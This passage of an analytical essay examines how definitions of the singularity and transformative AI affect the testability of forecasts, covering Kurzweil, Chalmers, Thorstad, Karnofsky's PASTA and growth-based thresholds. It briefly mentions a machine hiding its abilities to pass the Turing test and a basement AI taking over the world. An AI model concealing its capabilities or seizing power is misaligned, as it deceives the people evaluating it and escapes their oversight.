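The 2024 book keeps the dates 2029 and "around 2045", although *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, a review in the science magazine Nautilus, puts the singularity some time in the 2040s. The emphasis of the definition has changed. Kurzweil now uses "the singularity" to mean people merging with AI, when nanotechnology connects their brains to virtual neurons in the cloud and extends their minds many millions-fold. On his earlier figures, a millionfold extension of ten billion minds would take about 10^32 calculations per second, a thousandth of the 2005 requirement. But it would also take brain-computer interfaces, which are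 not part of the 2005 requirement. A world with vast machine intelligence but no such interfaces would meet only the old criterion, so it is hard to know what Kurzweil would count as a failure in 2045.

The earlier date has a similar problem. The book predicts that in 2029 AI will pass the Turing test, meaning that judges who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a person. Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday that his 1999 forecast also covered AGI, which he explained as a computer that can do anything a human can. A machine could pass a test of conversation long before it could do all of that. Alan Turing also did not specify how to run the test, so others have to set the rules. Kurzweil has a bet on the outcome with Mitch Kapor, and considers the rules they wrote much more difficult than other versions. GPT-4.5 passed under the looser rules of the San Diego experiment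 four years before 2029.

Kurzweil adds that a machine able to pass the Turing test will have to hide some of its abilities, since instant answers to any mathematical problem would reveal that it is a machine. He therefore expects AI at that level to be far better than the best humans in most fields. If so, it would already satisfy many versions of the definition of the singularity as the birth of AI, sixteen years before the date he gives for the singularity.

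### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates Good's argument as a series of premises, so that an opponent has to choose which one to deny. He uses three terms:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

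His argument has three premises, each of which holds only "absent defeaters":

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose these timescales to be conservative, and thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, but thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

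In *When Is “Soon”?*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to the loose terms. He thought Chalmers seemed inspired by scenarios in which a harmless-looking machine in a basement becomes powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world, yet tried to appear more general by speaking only of "within centuries". Chalmers can fairly answer that a weaker conclusion is easier to defend and still interesting. But evidence that AI++ will arrive within a century or two is not evidence that it will arrive over a weekend, and readers could easily believe the second claim because Chalmers had argued well for the first.

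Chalmers's case for moving from AI to AI+ relies on an extendible method, which he defines as one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If developers create AI by machine learning, for instance, they will probably soon find a better learning algorithm or run the process for longer. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but he points out that it isn't extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Similarly, emulating a brain more accurately only produces a more accurate copy. He replies that such copies could run on faster hardware and help researchers find an extendible method.

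The definition of an extendible method includes the word "easily", so it more or less guarantees that AI+ will soon follow once someone has such a method. The timing is then uncertain only because the method that first produces AI may not be extendible. Past experience with software suggests that people will be able to improve the method, but is less informative about how long it takes to get from the level of an average person to that of the best. Chess programs took at least four years to do this, in a single game with a clear measure of success.

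Chalmers uses mathematical induction for the step from AI+ to AI++. If each generation of AI can design a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed ratio, enough generations will reach any level of intelligence. With a ratio of 1.1, intelligence multiplies by a hundred in 49 generations. The crucial assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

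If the thesis is false, the sequence may stall. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these gains never take the system more than about 21% above its starting point. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but considers the opposite at least as likely. He argues that Turing's design abilities exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount, yet Turing's work led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing important.

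Like Good's premises, the induction contains no dates. If each of the 49 generations takes two years, the whole sequence takes 98 years. If each takes a month, the sequence takes about four years. If the first takes two years and every later one takes half as long as the one before, all 49 fit into four years. Chalmers acknowledges that his formal conclusion leaves out "soon after", and adds a premise to support that claim, that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain. Faster thinking would shorten the design work, but it would do less to shorten steps such as building a chip factory or waiting for the result of an experiment.

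Chalmers also has an answer for critics such as Kelly who deny that intelligence is a single quantity. His argument needs only two capacities, which he calls G and H. G amplifies itself, so systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with still more. H is a capacity that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming ability and H the ability to do science. The argument therefore doesn't have to rank people and machines on one scale, but the date of the singularity then depends on which capacity is chosen as H. Programming ability could improve a lot before it helped much with making peace, for instance, and Chalmers leaves open how strongly such capacities are linked.

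### Defeaters

Chalmers calls anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems a defeater. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational. People might not want to build AI+, governments might forbid it, or the AI+ systems might decide that creating successors was against their interests. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely. But when he discussed the matter at West Point, cadets and staff generally agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

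Chalmers does not define a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make his conclusion nearly trivial. Still, the exception for defeaters makes the forecast harder to refute. Suppose that AI+ exists for fifty years without AI++, and that developers complain throughout of a chip shortage. A believer could call the shortage a defeater and keep the argument. A sceptic could reply that the systems never had the capacity to design better successors with the chips available, which would make the third premise false. Chalmers concedes that the line between a defeater and a lack of capacity is blurry, and that resource limits could count as either. This hardly matters for his purposes, but anyone scoring the forecast would need a list of defeaters in advance.

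### If human-level AI arrives in 2029

Suppose, then, that human-level AI arrives in 2029 and no defeater occurs. The three authors would expect the singularity at very different times.

Vinge expected people to be in the Post-Human era "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman AI. He gave no figure for the gap between human-level and superhuman AI, writing only that more intelligent beings could follow "shortly thereafter". If human-level AI arrives in 2029 and "shortly thereafter" means within a year, his Post-Human era begins by 2030. Kurzweil's gap of 16 years puts the singularity in 2045. Chalmers's argument has two steps after human-level AI, each within decades. He doesn't say how many decades, but if each step took at most thirty years, the latest date would be 2089.

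| | Starting point | Interval | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | First superhuman mind | A month or two | 2030, if that mind appears within a year of human-level AI |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 16 years | 2045 |
| Chalmers | Human-level AI | Two steps, each "within decades" | 2089, if each step takes at most 30 years |

Someone who predicts only that the singularity will come at or after human-level AI can adopt each of these intervals in turn. If human-level AI arrives in 2029 and nothing remarkable has happened by 2031, the quick version has failed, but Kurzweil's runs until 2045. If nothing remarkable has happened by then either, Chalmers's runs until 2089. Even then, a defender could say that "decades" meant four or five per step, which would extend the deadline to 2109 or 2129.

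If Chen and colleagues are right that current AI has reached human level, the period covered by Chalmers's first "soon after" has already begun, and on the thirty-year reading nobody could say his prediction had failed until the 2050s.

### Whether the second step follows at all

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that there is good reason to expect the later steps. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he takes the hypothesis to be that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that it depends on growth assumptions without enough support, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides that support. Part of his case is that diminishing returns could stop an explosion. He only has to show that the arguments for an explosion are too weak to rule this out.

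His reply to Bostrom shows where the disagreement lies. Bostrom uses the word "recalcitrance" for how hard a system is to improve, so that

rate of improvement = effort / recalcitrance

If a steady human effort has doubled the intelligence of machines every eighteen months, then recalcitrance must have halved with each doubling. If the machines then supply the effort, and that effort also rises in proportion to their intelligence, the rate of improvement grows with the square of intelligence, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Most of this conclusion follows from the first assumption. According to an online *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad answers that hardware, not intelligence, has been doubling. He argues that over the past fifty years better hardware has brought diminishing returns in intelligence, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

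This seems right as a criticism of Bostrom's figure, since doubling a machine's transistors does not double its intelligence. But it faces a problem that Chalmers raises for his own argument, which is that growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on a logarithmic version of that scale. Without an agreed measure of intelligence, it is hard to test either the claim that intelligence has doubled every eighteen months or the claim that it has grown more and more slowly relative to hardware.

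Perhaps the best reply to Thorstad is that growth can accelerate despite diminishing returns if the feedback is strong enough. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make this argument about economic output. *The limits to explosive growth*, an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation that disputes their conclusion, describes how it works. In the model, the parameter α measures how much output rises as society builds up inputs such as machines and AI workers. If α is 0.68, doubling those inputs raises output by only about 60%, so returns are diminishing. But part of the extra input goes into research, and if the resulting ideas raise productivity by a further 25%, output doubles. With a slightly higher α, output more than doubles, which allows still more inputs, and growth accelerates. Erdil and Besiroglu find that this can happen with α as low as 0.68, even though new ideas are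 getting harder to find.

The Foundation for American Innovation objects that the result needs "mammoth assumptions", including that the spread of knowledge fully offsets the diminishing returns. The reply also concerns the size of an economy, not the intelligence of a machine. It undermines any argument that diminishing returns alone rule out an explosion, but it doesn't establish that one would come soon, because growth can accelerate for a long time before anyone calls it explosive.

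Human-level AI might lead to superintelligence within months, within decades, or never, so its arrival cannot define the singularity. Anyone who defines the singularity as the period after human-level AI assumes that Thorstad is wrong before looking at any evidence, and would have to say the singularity had happened even if superintelligence never followed.

### Two claims in place of one

A forecaster can avoid this by stating the interval. Here is one way to do so with Kurzweil's numbers:

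- By 31 December 2029, an AI system will pass the Turing test under the rules of Kurzweil's bet with Kapor.
- Within sixteen years of the day a system passes, the world will build computers with a total capacity of at least 10^35 calculations per second in a single calendar year.

Either claim can fail without the other. If a system passes in 2028 and progress in chips then slows down, the forecaster will have been right about AI but will prove wrong about computing in 2044. If no system passes until 2035, the forecaster was wrong about AI, and the claim about computing remains open until 2051. Kurzweil, however, derived 2045 from the trend in computing, so a Turing test passed in 2035 would presumably leave his date unchanged and shorten the gap to ten years. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether they mean a fixed date or an interval after the test is passed.

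Treating the date of human-level AI and the explosion that might follow as separate claims also makes it clearer what people disagree about. Chalmers in 2010 would have doubted a date as early as 2029 but found a later explosion plausible, while Thorstad's objections apply only to the explosion. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% probability to human-level AI by 2029 and, if that happens, a 30% probability to a singularity within the following sixteen years, while another gives 30% and 80%. Each puts the chance of both at 24%, so they would give the same answer to a single question about the singularity despite disagreeing about both steps.

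## Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI: a change as large as the industrial revolution

Some of the researchers who take an intelligence explosion most seriously have stopped using the word "singularity". Bostrom (2014) dropped it in *Superintelligence* because people had used it in too many different senses and it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura" of techno-utopian associations. Most of these meanings and associations had no bearing on his argument, so he used more precise terms. He was interested in the idea of an intelligence explosion, particularly the prospect of superintelligence.

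Replacing the word "singularity" removes its associations but doesn't make a forecast much easier to test. People can still disagree about how far a superintelligence has to exceed human performance, and in which domains. The Transpolitica chapter keeps the word "singularity", although its author also complains that people use it in many different ways.

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) made a larger change to the definition. He defined the AI he was worried about by how much it would change the world, and left open what kind of machine it would be. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which planned to make the risks of advanced AI a priority that year.

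### Two definitions from 2016

Karnofsky defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that "precipitates a transition" at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, both of which, in his view, had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. Grantmakers want to know how many people a development would affect, and how deeply, so he asked which developments in history had mattered most and whether AI could compare.

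He acknowledged that this leaves a great deal to individual judgment, so he added a more detailed definition. An AI system or technology is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- **Research.** It can do everything that human scientists would have to do, without their help, to develop some other technology, and people eventually come to regard that technology as the main driver of such a transition.
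- **Labour.** It can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- **Direct effect.** It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The labour condition comes closest to being one a forecaster could test, because it has a threshold, a limit on cost and a base year. The base year fixes the list of jobs as it stood in 2016. Otherwise the list would keep changing as people moved to work that machines could not do, and AI might never reach half of it, however much work it had taken over.

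An AI can meet Karnofsky's condition by either jobs or wages, and the two measures can give different results. Suppose that the best-paid 40% of full-time workers earn 65% of all wages. An AI that could do only their work would qualify by wages but not by jobs, while one that could do only the other workers' jobs would qualify only by jobs. Much of the world's work in 2016 was physical, so an AI without a body would probably have to qualify by wages.

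The research and direct-effect conditions are harder to test because both refer back to a transition like the industrial revolution, which makes them as vague as the rough definition. Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. An AI that could do most of the work of 2016 would meet the labour condition even if governments banned it and it caused no transition. Software that made human scientists ten times as productive might set off a new industrial revolution even though it could not work unaided, could not do half the world's jobs and was not itself the main cause.

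Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% probability of arriving within twenty years (by 2036). He considered this figure moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. Two years earlier, Bostrom had called twenty years a sweet spot for predictions of radical change, because it is close enough to get attention but far enough away for a string of breakthroughs to seem possible. It may also be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career. Karnofsky's forecast has the same horizon but is much more modest than the ones Bostrom was mocking. It is also hard to refute, since an event with a probability of 10% fails to happen nine times out of ten.

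### Transformation without AGI

An AI qualifies as transformative because of the effects its work has, or could have, on the world, whereas the terms AGI and superintelligence describe the system itself. A transformative AI doesn't need consciousness, emotions or most human abilities, and nobody has to compare its intelligence with that of people. Even a giant look-up table would count if it transformed the economy.

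Under this definition, an AI can be transformative without being AGI. Karnofsky's main example is a system that reads scientific papers, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, speeding up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a system might be unable to cook a meal or comfort a child. A system that accelerated only a few important sciences might also qualify. He was less sure whether AI that greatly improved surveillance by reducing the labour needed to interpret data would qualify, and said the answer would depend on the details.

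Convergence Analysis, a research group that defends the term, gives more dramatic cases. In one, narrow AI revolutionises energy production and ends scarcity. In another, a totalitarian state uses AI to defeat its rivals and make its rule extremely stable. In a third, somebody uses AI to develop a virus that kills nearly everybody. The last two would be disasters, so the definition has to cover large changes whether they are good or bad.

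An AI can also be AGI without being transformative. Suppose a laboratory builds a machine that can do anything a person can, but each hour of its work costs a million dollars. The machine would be AGI by most definitions, but it would fail Karnofsky's labour condition because of its cost, and it might change very little until somebody made it cheaper.

Karnofsky nevertheless expected that AGI would likely meet his labour condition if it came. If he is right, transformative AI should arrive no later than AGI, so any forecast for AGI gives a rough latest date for transformative AI. This inference depends on AGI being affordable, which its definition does not guarantee.

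### How large the industrial revolution was

Most people who came across Open Philanthropy's definition took it to mean a much smaller change than intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser partly attributes this to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to a far more modest change.

To show how large a change he meant, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more just after the industrial revolution than after any other event he considered, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars and what some people call the second and third industrial revolutions. He left out the agricultural revolution, the other of the two events Karnofsky used for comparison, because it mostly took place before recorded history.

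The charts are good evidence that "comparable to the industrial revolution" is a very high standard, but Muehlhauser did not specify how many of the six measures would have to change, by how much or how quickly. If AI doubled life expectancy but left incomes unchanged, people could reasonably disagree about whether the change was comparable.

The comparison also depends on the measure. One critic of the definition dated the industrial revolution from 1760 to 1840 and noted that the world economy almost tripled in those eighty years. By the estimates he used, it grew roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Computers and software were an essential part of that growth, so by this measure existing software might already have caused a change as large as the industrial revolution.

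The best reply is probably that the industrial revolution stands out because it changed the growth trend. Economies had grown very slowly for thousands of years before it and grew much faster afterwards, whereas the growth after 1940 built on an economy that was already growing fast. The relevant comparison is then between growth rates before and after. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*, Cotra defines transformative AI this way, as AI capable of accelerating economic growth tenfold.

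### Three levels of transformation

Other people still used the term differently after Open Philanthropy's clarification. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, preferred "transformative AI" to "AGI" but found all the existing definitions ambiguous. Allan Dafoe had defined it as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", which leaves "radical" undefined. Michael Horowitz had placed it between narrow-task AI and superintelligence, a range that could include almost anything. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought Karnofsky's definition was more specific but still could not tell what would count as comparable to the industrial revolution. Meanwhile, consultants and the White House were describing the AI of 2018 as already transforming business and society.

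Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose that a transformative change must at least be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources of the time. They then separate changes by how many parts of life they affect and how extreme they are. This produces three levels:

- **Narrowly transformative AI** could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
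- **Transformative AI** could irreversibly change most important aspects of life and society, as electricity did. One sign of it would be a general rise in productivity.
- **Radically transformative AI** could do this and also radically change the measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

Electricity falls between the narrow and radical levels. The change it brought is practically irreversible, because abolishing electricity today would disrupt hospitals and international trade and very likely kill a great many people. It goes beyond the narrow level because it affected nearly every part of life. But it falls short of the radical level because electricity alone does not seem to have changed health, wealth and the other long-run measures as much as the industrial revolution did.

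An AI exactly as important as electricity would be transformative by some definitions and not by others. Convergence Analysis defines transformative AI as AI that causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to affect all of society. It uses the agricultural and industrial revolutions as loose benchmarks, but its wording would also cover electricity.

| Definition | Would AI as important as electricity qualify? |
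|---|---|
| Karnofsky's rough definition | No |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, "transformative" | Yes |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, "radically transformative" | No |
| Convergence Analysis | Yes |

Two people with identical expectations about AI could give dates for "transformative AI" that are decades apart, because one means a change as large as electricity and the other means one as large as the industrial revolution. Asking how large a change each has in mind would clear this up.

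The levels are less useful for deciding whether a forecast has come true. Irreversibility is difficult to confirm, because the clearest proof is that a serious attempt to reverse the change has failed. Irreversible changes are also common. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, first patented in 1878, which people now consider a poor arrangement of keys but are very unlikely to replace. A change can be permanent without mattering much, so its level depends mostly on what counts as "most important aspects of life" and "radical", which are again matters of judgment.

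All three levels also depend on an AI's potential to cause a change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose this wording because nobody can be certain of a technology's effects in advance. But this wording, like "at or after" in definitions by the birth of AI, sets no deadline for the change.

If AI had to pass through the lower levels first, forecasters could treat an effect as large as electricity's as a warning of something larger. The historical examples are mixed. Steam power began as a single technology and helped to start a much wider change, while nuclear weapons transformed warfare but did not lead directly to anything broader. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that radically transformative AI might also arrive without any smaller transformation before it. If so, forecasters could not take a lack of economic change as a sign that nothing large was coming.

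### PASTA

By 2021 Karnofsky was using a looser definition of transformative AI. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* describes it as AI powerful enough to bring people into a "new, qualitatively different future". He concentrates on one kind, PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), which is any system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all the human work involved in speeding up science and technology.

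PASTA resembles the research condition of 2016, but it doesn't require the resulting technology to be credited with a revolution. PASTA is a capability, so the definition has moved back towards what AI can do. It still differs from AGI, because a collection of specialised programs might automate research without any of them being generally intelligent, and a generally intelligent program might not be capable enough to do research.

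Karnofsky expects PASTA to be transformative because of a feedback loop. New ideas make societies richer, but the supply of ideas depends on how many people there are to think of them, and people take decades to raise and train. If AI could do all the work of research, more computers would mean more researchers, whose ideas could create the wealth to buy still more computers. Good described a similar loop, but his machines design better machines, while Karnofsky's AI improves technology in general.

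One reader of Karnofsky's series objected that neither term was precise enough for scoring a forecast. Many different outcomes could arguably count as a qualitatively different future, and the definition of PASTA doesn't specify how much faster science has to become. By the standards of past scientists, machines already do most scientific work, since they do the calculations, illustrations and simulations. The reader thought the step from 90% to 99% automation could likewise take years, with growth no faster than people are used to.

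How much automation speeds up research depends on what else takes time. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of human work and nothing else. If machines do 90 of those hours almost instantly, the project goes ten times as fast, and if they do 99, it goes a hundred times as fast. If the project also includes 50 hours of waiting for experiments, it takes 150 hours without automation. Automating 90% of the human work cuts this to 60 hours, and automating all of it cuts it to 50, which is only three times as fast. Both cases end in PASTA, but only the first speeds up research enough to look much like an explosion.

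Karnofsky agreed that "transformative AI" was vague and that he could not simply hand it to superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records of predicting well-defined events. He kept the term because it pointed at something important and he knew of no better way to do so. On PASTA, he believed that enough automation would make science progress faster than ever before, but accepted that his series had not tightly proved this. The reader answered that a concept unsuitable for scoring would be a strange choice for a forecast. Karnofsky had said that if he could have a good estimate of only one number, he would probably choose the year in which people develop transformative AI.

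Forecasting a vague event can still be reasonable. Someone who wants to know how long is left to make AI safe could instead forecast the year in which AI can replace 99% of fully remote jobs. That question is clearer, but the forecaster then has to work out how the date relates to the deadline for safety, which is also vague. This justifies keeping the vague question, but it should be asked alongside the one about remote jobs, because forecasts of remote jobs can be proven wrong.

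### A singularity for companies

Another proposal keeps the word "singularity" but applies it to companies. A "tech company singularity" occurs when a technology company becomes fully general, meaning it could become a world leader in essentially any industry with about a year of effort if its board and chief executive agreed to try. AGI might make this possible, but a company could also reach this point before anybody had built AGI. The proposal's originator predicted in July 2021 that it would happen between 2030 and 2035, and in April 2022 changed the range to 2027–2033.

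This definition is clearly better than "surpasses human intelligence" because it is easier to check. Analysts already rank companies within an industry, and the one-year limit runs from the date of the board's decision. If a company tried to enter several new industries, outsiders could see whether it succeeded.

However, a company still qualifies if it has the ability but chooses not to use it, perhaps to avoid the attention of regulators, and then nobody outside the company could confirm that the event had happened. In some industries, even a superb newcomer might not take the lead within a year because of unavoidable delays. Clinical trials of a new drug, for example, usually last for years. On the other hand, a rich enough company could enter many industries in less than a year without any AI, by buying the leading firm.

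A forecaster could deal with these problems by writing a stricter version. For example, a named judge might draw three industries at random from a published list. A single company would have to enter all three without buying an existing firm, and rank first by worldwide sales in each within twelve months. A company that never tried would not count, so this version would miss a capability that a company kept secret, but people could agree on whether the forecast had come true.

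### Waiting for the consequences

The consequences that define transformative AI may appear long after the AI is developed. In a footnote to its clarification, Open Philanthropy compares AI with the industrial revolution, whose eventual impact may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, although most of it came later. The organisation therefore forecast at least a 10% chance that by 2036 people would have developed AI that made changes of that size very likely, whether or not the changes had happened by then.

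An economist in 1810 would have struggled to recognise the industrial revolution. On a chart of world output in Bostrom's book, the line rises visibly above zero only in the last hundred years or so. The chart exaggerates the delay, because steady exponential growth on a linear scale always looks flat at first and steep near the end. But even a chart that corrected for this would probably have shown little in 1810.

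*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review published in April by the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the text, and the human researchers checked it. The review separates three stages that forecasters often confuse. First, a system with a given capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Next, widely used products and workflows include that capability. Finally, productivity, jobs, national security or world politics change measurably. The review notes that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

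Suppose that in 2034 a company builds an AI that can cheaply do most of the work people did in 2016, that businesses adopt it widely around 2040, and that its effects become as large as the industrial revolution's by 2060. Karnofsky's labour condition and his rough definition would both date transformative AI to 2034, before his forecast period ended in 2036. Someone could confirm in 2034 that the system met the labour condition by testing it, but could not confirm that it met the rough definition until decades later.

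The length of the delay is disputed. American factories saw productivity gains across whole sectors only two to four decades after they began to adopt electricity. If the same applied to an AI built in 2034, the gains would appear between 2054 and 2074. Sarma and colleagues caution that software spreads much faster than electric motors, and note that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But using a chatbot takes far less change than reorganising a factory, so this is weak evidence about productivity. They also mention that very capable AI might help with its own deployment. Convergence Analysis argues that if transformative AI takes the form of AGI agents, "adoption" is the wrong way to think about it, because the pace would depend on the agents' goals and abilities.

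Some definitions are meant to apply whether or not the AI is deployed. Convergence Analysis quotes one from Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, which counts any AI that would bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution "if deployed widely". Under this definition, an AI that governments had banned could still qualify. But a judge would have to estimate what would have happened without the ban, and judges who disagree about the economics of AI will disagree about that too.

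The forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* describes a related problem. Suppose the AI of 2025 could start a transition, but a better model arrives in 2026, before the older one has had much effect, and starts the transition instead. It is unclear whether the AI of 2025 was transformative. If it was, the first transformative AI may be a system that hardly anyone remembers. If it was not, whether a system counts depends on how soon its replacement appears, which has nothing to do with the system itself. The post adds that some forecasters think current AI would eventually transform the world, but that later AI will do so faster. Under some definitions, these forecasters already believe that transformative AI exists.

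Even after a transition, people would have to agree that AI had caused it, because Karnofsky's research and direct-effect conditions both require a single main driver. The industrial revolution is a discouraging precedent, since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone report that scholars do not widely agree on how much of it was due to the steam engine alone. Large historical changes seem to come from clusters of technologies that interact with other social factors. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI may be different because it is a general method that produces a whole cluster of technologies, from language processing to robotics. That would make it easier to credit AI as a category, but not to decide which system was the transformative one. A future boom might also depend on cheap energy, better chips and new laws, and historians could disagree about how much each contributed.

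The labour condition avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't require any transition. Somebody could list the tasks workers did in 2016, weight them by jobs or wages, and test systems on a sample of them at a stated cost. That would be expensive, and the judges would need a rule for jobs that bundle many tasks together, but they could finish the work in the year the system appeared. However, passing the test would show only that AI could replace most workers. Judging whether the world was about to change would still require a theory of how quickly AI would be put to use.

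Researchers have moved towards measures of this sort. According to Sarma and colleagues, "transformative AI" still refers to AI that causes very large economic or social changes, but researchers often measure it by either a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. They list the automation of scientific research, including PASTA, as a separate definition of AGI. AI could easily meet one of the two common measures of transformative AI without meeting the other. If AI took over half of all office work and the world economy's growth rose from 3% to 6% a year, most people would say that AI had automated a substantial fraction of cognitive labour, but growth would only have doubled.

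## Definitions by economic growth

The tenfold acceleration comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, where she used it to quantify "as large as the industrial revolution". Growth in gross world product (GWP), the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. The world economy now grows by 2–3% a year, so AI that accelerated growth tenfold would raise it to 20–30%.

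Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, took the top of this range. He asked whether "explosive growth", meaning GWP growth of more than 30% a year, could occur by 2100. The time an economy takes to double at a growth rate *g* gives a better sense of how extreme this is:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

| Annual growth | Where the figure comes from | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
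|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Cotra, before 1700 | 693 years | 1.01 |
| 1% | Cotra, after 1850 | 70 years | 1.10 |
| 3% | Average since 1900 | 23 years | 1.34 |
| 20% | Cotra's lower figure | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | Davidson's threshold | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

The factor of ten is partly a matter of choice. Measured in percentage points, the industrial revolution raised growth by about 0.9, and the same increase today would take growth only from 3% to 3.9%. The historical figures are also uncertain. In the data that Davidson cites, growth first passed 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. If growth was already 0.3% before the industrial revolution, the rise to 1% was only about threefold, and a threefold rise today would mean growth of about 10%. The 30% threshold is therefore best seen as a convention, which is not a serious drawback in a test as long as everyone uses the same one.

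Cotra's definition, like Epoch's, covers AI that would have this effect if people used it wherever it would be profitable, so even a banned system could qualify. Davidson's threshold concerns actual growth, so a statistician can check whether growth has reached it.

One year of 30% growth might mean very little. Suppose a war cut world output by 40%, and output then grew by 50% in a single year. That growth would pass the threshold, although the economy would still be 10% smaller than before the war. A forecaster could rule this out by requiring output to be at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. The forecaster would also have to specify a data series, because world growth is lower when measured at market exchange rates than at purchasing power parity, since market rates give less weight to fast-growing poorer countries.

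### Productivity instead of output

In a research agenda published in 2025, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal define transformative AI by a sustained rise in the growth of total factor productivity, to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In the United States it grew by 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014, according to William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). Three to five times that rate would be 3–5% a year.

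This is a much lower threshold than Davidson's. If productivity grew by 4% a year and capital received 40% of income, output per worker would eventually grow by about 6.7% a year and double in about eleven years. That would be extraordinarily fast by modern standards, but far below Davidson's 30%.

An economy could also pass Davidson's threshold without passing the productivity threshold. If machines could build more machines without human help, and their owners reinvested enough of the output, the stock of machines could grow by 30% a year and output would grow with it. Each machine would produce no more than before, so productivity would not grow.

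### Growth that becomes infinite on a date

Growth at a steady 30% is still exponential, so it never leads to a singularity in the mathematical sense of a quantity becoming infinite. Sandberg's equation for knowledge does lead to one when φ is greater than 1. With φ written as 1 + *b*, *a* for the positive constant and *y* for output or population, the equation is:

dy/dt = a · y^(1+b)

The growth rate is dy/dt divided by *y*, which comes to a·y^b, so it rises with *y* whenever *b* is above zero.

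To find the date, divide both sides by y^(1+b) and integrate from a starting value *y*₀ at time zero:

1/y₀^b − 1/y^b = a · b · t

As *y* becomes infinite, 1/y^b falls to zero. This happens at the time

T = 1 / (a · b · y₀^b) = 1 / (b · g₀)

where *g*₀ is the growth rate at the start. The forecaster needs only two numbers, today's growth rate and *b*. If growth is 3% and *b* is 1, infinity is 33 years away. If *b* is 0.5, it is 67 years away, and if *b* is 0.1, it is more than three centuries away. A modest error in *b* can therefore move the date by decades.

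The equation also puts most of the acceleration near the end. With *b* equal to 1, growth takes 30 years to rise from 3% to 30%, and output becomes infinite little more than three years later. Real output can't become infinite, but growth would pass Davidson's threshold before the equation predicted that, so observers could compare actual growth with the curve while its predictions were still possible.

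### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted this equation to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and found that *b* was about 1 (Willms, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*). They reasoned that crowding slows the growth of most populations, such as fruit flies in a bottle, but that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at overcoming the limits of its environment.

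The fit gave a date of 2026.87 for infinite population, which is Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's 115th birthday. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was hardly meant seriously. Time reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite and was using the equation to draw attention to population growth.

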